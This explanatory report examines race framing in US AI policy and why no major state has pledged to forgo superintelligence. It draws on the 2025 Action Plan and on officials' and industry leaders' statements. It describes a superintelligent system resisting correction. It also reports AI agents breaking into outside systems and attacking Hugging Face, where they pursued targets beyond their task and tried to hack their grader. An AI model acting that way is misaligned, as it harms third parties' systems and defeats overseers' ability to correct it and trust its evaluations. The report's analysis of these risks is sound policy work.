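# Race framing in national AI strategies and the absence of state pledges to forgo superintelligence

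## Superintelligence, restraint pledges and race framing

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would surpass human cognitive abilities in nearly all domains. It does not exist yet, but several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, politicians and religious leaders have asked governments to forbid it, at least until someone can show how to control it. As of 4 December 2026, judging by public statements, no major state has promised to do so. One common explanation is that governments treat AI as a race that a country loses if it stops. Testing that explanation requires defining terms carefully, because officials and campaigners use "superintelligence", "pledge" and "race" to mean quite different things.

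Superintelligence would surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

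Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that President Trump issued an order in late September 2026 under which the White House will replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". In this usage "super intelligence", or SI, includes systems already on sale, so an American statement about "super intelligence" may have nothing to do with superintelligence in the original sense.

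The case for forgoing superintelligence rests on the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, without knowing for certain what goals the training instils. A system far cleverer than its makers could resist correction, because it could achieve almost any goal more easily if it kept running. Supporters of a prohibition argue that there might be no second chance after such a mistake. Rendall and colleagues treat the outcome as uncertain and cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

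### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand is best known from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only after scientists widely agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". A short preamble lists the feared harms, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security risks and human extinction.

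The prohibition does not cover ordinary AI products. In the accompanying release, Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers welcome AI tools that help people solve pressing problems but object to companies pursuing something more dangerous without oversight or broad public consent.

Scientific consensus concerns whether superintelligence can be controlled, while public buy-in concerns whether people want it. A government would therefore have to keep the prohibition if its scientists were satisfied but its voters were hostile. The Statement names no body to judge the consensus, sets no level of public support, and leaves open whether states should act by treaty or by national law. This vagueness probably helped it gather signatures, since people who disagree about enforcement could all sign it.

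The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the early count of signatures on the superintelligence petition at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders and public figures from left and right. A later count by the Future of Life Institute reached 71,390, of which 5,000 came from the same petition run by another group, Ekō. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that polling commissioned or run by the organisers found 64% in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo. The organisers' involvement is a reason for caution about the results, though wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The signatories signed as individuals, so the petition does not commit any state.

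### How a pledge differs from a treaty, a ban and a company's promise

A restraint pledge is a state's public promise not to build superintelligence, or not to let others build it, at least until people can reliably control it. The Statement demands slightly more, because it also requires public buy-in before the restraint is lifted. A government can make the pledge in a speech or a cabinet decision, without any other government's consent. But a pledge made this way is fragile, because a successor can withdraw it and rivals have no agreed right to check whether the state is keeping it.

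A treaty binds several states at once, and each can make its own restraint depend on that of the others. It requires negotiation and some means of verification. Verification is difficult because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles were.

A domestic ban is a law that courts can enforce against companies and laboratories under a state's jurisdiction, but it gives other governments no assurance beyond the text of the statute. Legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills for such bans in September 2026. A bill expresses only the position of its sponsors until a legislature passes it.

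Much of what campaigners now ask for takes this domestic route. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. A day later, Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, used *Statement* to ask every country to adopt licensing regimes, hold companies and executives liable, halt recursive self-improvement, and exclude non-compliant companies from national markets. A country that enacted all of these measures would go further than a pledge, perhaps without using the word superintelligence.

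A company's promise is weaker still. In late September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies joined Trump in signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, they promised to monitor their models through internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in outside auditors and give a board committee oversight. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies did not promise to forgo any system, or even to practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up. If one of them had forsworn superintelligence, its competitors could still have pursued it, and the United States would still have made no pledge of its own.

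### What the word "race" can mean

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one state will win and the others will lose. Rendall and colleagues document how well established it is in the United States. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

Remarks like these can carry three claims, and it is possible to accept one without the others.

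The mildest version of the race framing is that states compete for the best chips, the most able researchers, export markets and military advantage. Few people would dispute this, and it does not imply that the contest has an end, any more than competition in shipbuilding does.

A stronger claim is that the competition has a finish line, usually AGI or superintelligence. It is hard to say where that line is. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who say AGI has already arrived, and a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The estimated dates have since moved considerably earlier, but observers will struggle to identify who crossed the line first if they cannot agree whether anyone has crossed it.

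The most consequential claim is that the first state to reach superintelligence would gain lasting dominance. On this argument, recursive self-improvement would quickly turn a small lead into a huge one, which the leader would use to disarm everyone else. For instance, it could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Some writers conclude that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Others doubt it. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such attacks in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and that other analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

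If states are merely competing, a pledge to forgo superintelligence resembles giving up one class of weapon while contesting everything else. But if the first state to build it would dominate permanently, a pledge that rivals do not match could mean surrender. Officials seldom make clear in public speeches which they believe, and listeners can easily mistake evidence of ordinary competition for evidence that the winner would dominate permanently.

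Race framing also leaves out the possibility that no state wins. Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may get there first, the contest may lead to war, and humanity may lose control of what it has built, in which case every state loses. They argue against racing and reject the assumption that some party must win, though they accept that "at most one party could win".

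### Silence, refusal, principle and pledge

In 2025 most governments said nothing about superintelligence. By autumn 2026 many were openly stating their positions on it, and these positions fall into four kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Step | What the government has done | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Taken no public position on superintelligence | "Our strategy will bring AI into every hospital." |
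| Refusal | Considered the demand for restraint and rejected it | "We will not tie our hands while others build." |
| Principle of human control | Declared that humans must keep control of AI, without forgoing any system | "AI must always answer to people." |
| Restraint pledge | Promised not to build superintelligence, or not to let others build it, at least until people can reliably control it | "We will neither build superintelligence nor license it until we know how to control it." |

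A country's place on the scale depends only on official positions, meaning those of a head of state or government, a ministry or an adopted strategy. A single legislator's bill or an adviser's warning does not change that place. A government can also be on two steps at once, by refusing to slow down and affirming human control in the same speech.

On 15 September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Guo acknowledged the danger but did not name any system that China would refrain from building. His statement was therefore a principle rather than a pledge, and nobody could later use it to show that China had broken its word.

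### The search for an exception

The closest thing to a collective pledge appeared six days later. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Aguirre counts 22 countries, but the list covers 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. It includes Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain, as well as many smaller states such as Iceland, Estonia, Moldova, Kenya and Singapore. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories and that the text is not binding.

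The Call sets out a principle of human control and adds a programme of oversight. Its signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request is that UN members explore an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This would provide for a meeting but would not oblige anyone to stop at the threshold, and the signatories did not say where the threshold lies.

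Iceland and Moldova, two of the smaller signatories, have no company near the frontier of AI development and would give up little by pledging restraint, but they have not done so either. No pledge came out of the UN General Assembly that week, though Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and several leaders asked for stronger controls. Aguirre, whose institute would have had reason to celebrate a pledge, welcomed the speeches and then set out what governments still had to do.

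The Holy See, which conducts its own diplomacy and has made AI a central concern under Pope Leo XIV, comes closest in tone. The pope's first encyclical, published in May 2026, defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" at times, as quoted in NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed* (2026). The phrase concerns adopting AI, not whether to build it. In September the Vatican's top diplomat, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, warned that countries cannot "go it alone" and asked for common rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *For Pope Leo, the risk of an AI apocalypse* (2026). Later that month Leo rejected the suggestion that experts' fears were "fake news" and described a Vatican commission's search for ways to keep AI from "destroying humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*.

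Pope Leo's statements of 30 October come closer to the language of renunciation. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes him on a responsibility to guide, change and "when necessary, reject its applications", but he was supporting a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The same day, he told a Vatican gathering co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute that the most urgent task was to find international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice (Mint, *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*). The Holy See therefore stands with the signatories of the Call for Control, though it is somewhat more willing to ask for a slower pace.

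A pledge by a small state could have gone unnoticed if it drew no international coverage, but one by the United States, China, the United Kingdom or the European Union would have been widely reported.

### Four questions for a national strategy

National AI strategies rarely address the demand for a prohibition directly, so comparing them means asking the same things of each.

1. What goal does the government state? Dominance over rivals, wide adoption at home and catching up with a leader are different aims, and superintelligence is not equally necessary to all of them.
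2. How often does the strategy use the language of racing and winning? Frequency shows how prominent the framing is. A count cannot separate a slogan in a title from a premise on which policy depends, so it also matters which of the three claims the words carry.
3. Does the strategy name superintelligence or loss of control? A government that mentions neither may have nothing in view to renounce, whereas one that describes the danger and still makes no promise needs another explanation.
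4. What does the government promise not to do? Most strategies consist of things a government intends to build, fund or encourage, and a promise of restraint on some other matter, such as a particular weapon or a form of surveillance, would show that the state is willing to make such promises about AI at all.

The answers bear on whether a missing pledge reflects strategic calculation, disbelief in superintelligence or fear of looking weak.

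## The United States AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 January 2025, three days after he returned to office, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its one-sentence policy section commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote national security, economic competitiveness and human flourishing. Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this goal.

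Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set broad safety, security and civil rights requirements, as summarised in AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. For instance, developers of the most powerful models had to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack, a legal database. Three days later he told the same advisers to find any remaining Biden measures that stood in the way of dominance, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

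Biden had not pledged to forgo superintelligence either. He required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models but left them free to build such models. The lack of an American pledge therefore predates Trump's race slogans, which don't explain why Biden, who took the dangers more seriously, also made none. Part of the reason may be that Biden's officials also wanted to stay ahead of China.

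The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It carries the names of three Trump advisers: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, a technology investor who was then special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They write that Executive Order 14179 called on America to retain its dominance "in this global race". Trump's order refers to leadership and dominance but does not contain the word "race", which his advisers added.

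### Three pillars, thirty headings

Steakin (2025) reported in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* that the plan contains over 90 federal actions. These fall under 30 headings, which the White House groups into three pillars.

The first pillar, on accelerating innovation, contains half of the plan's headings. Federal agencies are to identify and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider limiting AI funding for states whose AI laws might make that funding less effective. Earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations are also to be reviewed in case they "unduly burden AI innovation". The rest of the pillar promotes the use of AI through sandboxes where companies can test products under relaxed rules, training for workers, automated laboratories, better scientific datasets, and wider adoption in the civil service and the armed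 forces. The White House also wants American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

The second pillar, on AI infrastructure, calls for faster environmental permits for data centres and chip factories, federal land to build them on, a larger electricity grid, and apprenticeships for electricians and air-conditioning technicians.

The third pillar covers foreign policy. The United States is to sell allies complete packages of chips, models, software and standards, resist Chinese influence in international bodies, and tighten the export controls that keep advanced chips from its adversaries. Allies that do not follow American controls may face secondary tariffs.

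Much of the plan is ordinary industrial policy. A government could want more electricians and faster permits without believing that AI is a race, and could still want them after pledging not to build superintelligence. The export controls, however, would have little purpose without a rival.

### The argument of the introduction

The case for all these measures takes up two pages at the front, and it runs as follows:

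1. The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI.
2. Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits.
3. The United States and its allies must therefore win, just as America won the space race.
4. Winning will bring a golden age, and to win, America must innovate faster than its competitors and dismantle unnecessary regulation.

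Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio offer no evidence for the opening claim, and they do not name the rival in these two pages. Commentators immediately took it to be China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), for example, described the policy as aiming at supremacy "in the race with China". The plan later describes China as a country that has expanded its power grid quickly, produces models that may repeat Communist Party talking points, and has too much influence on international standards. It is also unclear whether America is pursuing dominance or defending it. The introduction says the country is racing "to achieve" dominance, while the executive order refers to sustaining it. The third pillar opens by saying that America already leads in data centres, computing hardware and models, which makes the task one of keeping a lead, with no end point.

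The claim about standards has some merit, because developers and customers tend to build on the most widely used technology, and switching later is expensive. But countries can also influence standards and rules without having the largest industry. The White House complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance, though by its own account China does not have the leading AI industry. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance cited the European Union's Digital Services Act as a prime example of excessive caution (The Daily Signal, 2025). That law binds American platforms, even though Europe's technology sector is far smaller than America's.

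The economic benefits do not follow neatly from size either. The first pillar of *America's AI Action Plan* identifies slow adoption in large organisations, not necessarily a shortage of models, as the main obstacle to realising AI's potential. The White House's summary page for the plan goes further, stating that growth ultimately comes from the uses of technology. If so, a country with the second-best models but the best hospitals, factories and schools to use them in might gain more than the leader. The military benefits fit the idea of a race better because military strength is relative. The plan accordingly calls for regular assessments of how far American, rival and adversary security establishments have adopted AI. But intelligence agencies must keep repeating this comparison, with no date on which one side has won for good.

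The argument that AI's large benefits mean the United States must win relies on a comparison with the space race that is weaker than it looks. In 1961, President Kennedy set a clear goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out, and everyone could see when American astronauts achieved it in 1969. The Soviet Union lost but kept launching rockets and space stations. In 1967, during the race, both countries signed the Outer Space Treaty and promised not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, so rivals can evidently renounce the most dangerous use of a technology while competing over it.

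Most of the benefits promised in the golden age do not depend on any country winning the race. The plan's introduction lists new materials, medicines and ways to harness energy, mathematical breakthroughs, and the reading of ancient scrolls. A drug discovered in Shanghai would also cure patients in Ohio. Only the promised gains in competitiveness and national security depend on being ahead of other countries. The plan then describes the opportunity as America's "to seize, or to lose", and does not mention an outcome in which every country loses.

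### What winning would consist of

The Action Plan never defines winning. It comes closest in scattered sentences saying that America should have the largest AI ecosystem, the most powerful AI systems in the world, technology that serves as the "gold standard" abroad, and allies who build on it. Trump's epigraph sets the most demanding goal, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". America could meet some of these conditions without meeting others. If American companies had the most powerful models while most of the world ran cheaper Chinese ones, an official could describe the race as won or lost with equal justification.

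In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (November 2025), Chivvis and Kahl asked what it means to beat China in AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution went further on a New York Times podcast in May 2026, arguing that it is hard to speak of a race at all because the United States and China have such different goals.

The plan plainly makes the mildest of the three claims that race language can carry, which is that states compete. Its title and the phrase "roadmap to victory" suggest a finish line, but the plan does not define one. It presents lasting dominance as an aspiration, to be achieved through market share, standards and alliances, and does not mention a machine that improves itself until no rival can catch up. However, the statement that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" would conflict with a pledge to forgo superintelligence, because America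 could not then stand aside while another country built it.

### The words and their absence

A count of the whole text, including footnotes, gives the following.

| Term | Occurrences | Where |
|---|---|---|
| "race" | 9 | Title, Trump's epigraph, six in the introduction, one in the section on the power grid |
| "win", "winning", "won" | 6 | Title, four in the introduction, one in the section on the power grid |
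| "dominance" | 8 | Epigraph, three in the introduction, two in the infrastructure pillar, two in the name of the National Energy Dominance Council |
| "superintelligence" | 0 | |
| "general intelligence" or "AGI" | 0 | |
| "loss of control" | 0 | |

Of the nine uses of "race", one refers to the space race, and the one in the epigraph is a verb. The count excludes a remark that other countries have "raced ahead" in collecting scientific data.

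In the 21 pages that contain the policies, "race" appears once, in a sentence about electricity. The White House uses the framing mainly to address the public, and almost never in its instructions to agencies. The framing does have a role in the policy, since the introduction gives the race as the reason for removing regulation and the third pillar treats AI as a contest for allies and markets. But most of the 90-odd actions would read the same without it. Trump used similar language in December 2025, when he opened a further order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by saying that leadership in AI would promote American "dominance across many domains".

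The plan's restraints apply chiefly to regulators. Under the plan, the federal government is not to smother AI in bureaucracy or interfere with states that pass "prudent" laws. It also will not buy language models it considers ideologically biased or allow adversaries' equipment into American data centres. These commitments limit rules, purchases and suppliers, but do not prohibit developing any particular kind of AI.

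The plan does not address superintelligence. It appeared three months before the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so it was not a response to that statement's demand. However, Sacks, who co-wrote the plan, showed within three weeks of its publication that he was familiar with the idea of superintelligence.

### Safety research, evaluations and biosecurity

The Action Plan does acknowledge danger. Its section on interpretability, control and robustness describes the inner workings of the most advanced systems as "poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do. The plan proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon body that funds high-risk technology. The programme would study interpretability, which means finding out how a model arrives at its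 outputs, and ways to control AI systems and make them resistant to attack. The plan also proposes a hackathon in which academics would probe systems for weaknesses.

Scientists would have to solve these problems before anyone could build superintelligence safely. A restraint pledge would delay development until the research was done, but the White House wants both to proceed at the same time. It says the research is needed because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake.

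The Action Plan covers evaluation under two headings. The first is about measurement in general and calls for test sites, meetings at least twice a year, and guidelines for federal agencies. The second is about national security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, is to test frontier models for their potential to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It is also to examine foreign models for hidden back doors. The Action Plan justifies this work partly by rivalry, reasoning that because America leads, the risks in its own models are likely to be a preview of what adversaries will soon possess.

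The biosecurity section is the firmest. AI could help a malicious person design a pathogen, but that person would still need physical DNA. The White House therefore wants every institution that receives federal research money to order synthetic DNA and similar molecules only from suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. It asks for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

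None of these measures limits what a company may build, partly because of the form of the document. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy, classes the plan as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector, while McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, a law firm's summary, describes its contents as nonbinding policy goals. Form is not the whole explanation, because the plan does recommend an enforceable duty where a danger was thought to warrant it, in the biosecurity section, for laboratories that buy DNA. For AI developers it recommends partnership, with CAISI testing models together with the companies, and it sets no level of danger at which a company would have to stop training a model or hold back its release. The plan says the decision to release an open-weight model is "fundamentally up to the developer",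 although nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

Two measures that the plan proposes to keep the United States ahead could also help a government check whether a rival was keeping an agreement to forgo superintelligence. The plan calls for exploring features in advanced chips that report their location, so that smugglers cannot move them to "countries of concern". It also calls for American intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign frontier AI projects. Checking compliance with an agreement would require knowing who has large numbers of chips and what they are training on them.

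### The reasons officials gave

The Action Plan sets out the administration's goals but does not explain why it discounted the gravest risks. Statements that senior figures in the administration made during 2025 are better evidence of their reasons, which differed from person to person.

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, as Nover reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The Daily Signal reported that he added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window". His main worry was that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the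 Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, welcomed the speech as a sharp break with earlier summits, where some groups had sought to slow or pause AI development. The Action Plan later quoted the speech in its introduction.

In May, Ross Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times, asked Vance whether the American government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI. He did not dismiss the danger or say that pausing would be wrong in itself. His objection rested on what China might do, so a credible Chinese commitment to pause would weaken it, though he did not say that the United States would then pause.

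Sacks reasoned differently in a short essay posted on X on 9 August 2025 (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), which declared that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the essay in full and endorses it. Pessimists, Sacks wrote, had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He saw the opposite, with the top models scoring about the same on standard tests, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models specialising in different strengths. The models also still depended on people to set their objectives and check their output. He allowed that all this "could change".

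The observations were fair for the summer of 2025, but they do not support everything Sacks concluded from them. If no company is pulling away, then no company has yet had a runaway take-off. That is little evidence about whether one will happen later, or whether several companies might reach superintelligence at about the same time. Five companies with similar capabilities could also all lose control of their systems.

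Sacks's argument is also hard to reconcile with the plan he had just signed. If leads are short and rivals soon catch up, the AI race is ordinary competition, and America would lose far less by pledging to forgo superintelligence than the word "race" implies. Sacks did not draw that conclusion, presumably because he did not see superintelligence approaching, and he twice credited vigorous competition in the same essay with helping America to win the race.

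He also feared that corporations and the state would combine their power and use "Trust & Safety" to censor people, which he thought was the most likely dystopia. The White House (2025) release accompanying the plan quoted him on the need to avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". Someone with that fear might oppose a state-enforced ban on superintelligence even if he thought superintelligence possible, because the ban would give officials power over every large AI developer. Neither disbelief nor fear of looking weak fully accounts for this objection.

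Over the following months, Sacks shifted from criticizing the forecasts to criticizing the people who made them. Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) reports that he blamed public hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the race, according to Fortune (2026). He had left his post by June 2026, when Fortune called him the former AI czar.

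In the July release, Rubio said that "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable" because America had to remain the dominant force in AI to protect its economy and security. Taken literally, this rules out any deal in which America gives up a lead, whatever China offers in return. But the line reads like a slogan, and it is hard to know how literally he meant it.

Kratsios presented the administration's case to the United Nations Security Council on 24 September 2025. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* says he spoke for less than five minutes. He said the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide (Axios, 2025). According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, he also said that countries should keep control of their own AI policies and that the UN was the wrong place to manage the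 technology. His objection to international bodies governing AI does not rule out a restraint pledge, which a government can make alone, or an agreement between two governments.

In the same speech, Kratsios called existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets this as scepticism about the large-scale risks that would justify global rules. On that view, states have no reason to negotiate a pledge to forgo superintelligence. In his answer to Douthat, Vance had instead assumed that the danger might be real and that China's conduct was the obstacle. Both men served the same administration and supported the same policy, and the language of winning was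 compatible with both positions.

In February 2026, Kratsios repeated the rejection of global AI governance, arguing in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was a little more open in June. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the administration still opposed global frameworks, but it saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues and was discussing with allies joint responses to certain national security threats. Those discussions did not include China, the one country whose restraint Vance had asked about.

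## Washington's refusal to slow down in autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing got onto the internet and broke into other organisations' computer systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Trump and his allies then had to say publicly whether America would hold AI back for the sake of safety, a question the Action Plan had not addressed. They said it would not, citing the race with China among other reasons.

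### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his alarm. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

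He had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and mount cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. Amodei thought that an extra year or two spent on this work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed three steps:

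1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of continuous access its own employees have, so that they can check training as well as finished models and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
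3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop. A company that followed all three steps could still build superintelligence, but later and under more scrutiny.

Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects could move ahead and endanger national security. He therefore wants to enlarge the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by preventing the theft of models. He urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

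*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are less contradictory than they sound, because a longer lead gives a country more time to spend on safety. But pursuing both makes the third step harder. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

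Amodei expected little from a broad agreement with China anyway. According to Kumari, he ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, shared testing and a global standards body, and limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thought a broad agreement to slow AI down would be much harder, because each side would gain so much by cheating. A joint promise to forgo superintelligence would be among the hardest deals on his list. He would accept only a deal that both sides could verify thoroughly, or one so narrow that a breach would bring no overwhelming military advantage.

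### Support from rivals

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips involved, did not back the call and had dismissed the risks of AI as overblown.

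The heads of competing companies had agreed in public that their own technology was advancing too fast. They had also agreed on the first step, which any of them could take without help from Washington, but on little else. The second and third steps needed the administration's help.

### Trump and Sacks reply

Trump's first objection to slowing down was China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said on a trip to Ireland, repeating an old slogan. He added that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to the New Indian Express column. David Sacks, by then out of office, had argued that America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", as quoted in *China's AI runs on American chips* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

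This objection is less distinctive than it sounds, because Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. He and Trump disagreed over how much of its lead America could safely give up, and some analysts think it could give up a good deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies depend so heavily on following American ones that they would slow down too.

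Trump also applied the race argument unevenly. He treated it as decisive on safety but was willing to weigh it against other interests on trade. NDTV reports that he kept export controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, and that his administration held back from tougher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. Amodei wanted to stop both the H200 sales and the smuggling. There are reasons for Trump's caution, chiefly that Beijing can cut off the rare earths that American weapons makers need.

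Trump's second objection was that the danger did not exist. On 14 September he called the fears "a hoax" in a live phone call with Huang during a conference in Los Angeles, and said that robots were not going to take over the world. This was much blunter than Sacks's essay of August 2025, which had argued from evidence. Trump also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", which seems to imply that some danger does exist.

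The third objection concerned the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the motive was "regulatory capture", in which established companies help write rules that newer rivals cannot afford to follow. These claims are incompatible, because Anthropic could not profit from rules that would ruin it. Sacks's claim is more plausible. The New Indian Express column cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them.

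Sacks also wrote that if companies found their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they had a selfish reason to do so, since a damaging cyberattack by their products would expose them to huge liability claims. One company can slow down without permission, but Amodei's complaint was that this would not be enough while others carried on. Companies that want to slow down together may need the government's permission, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

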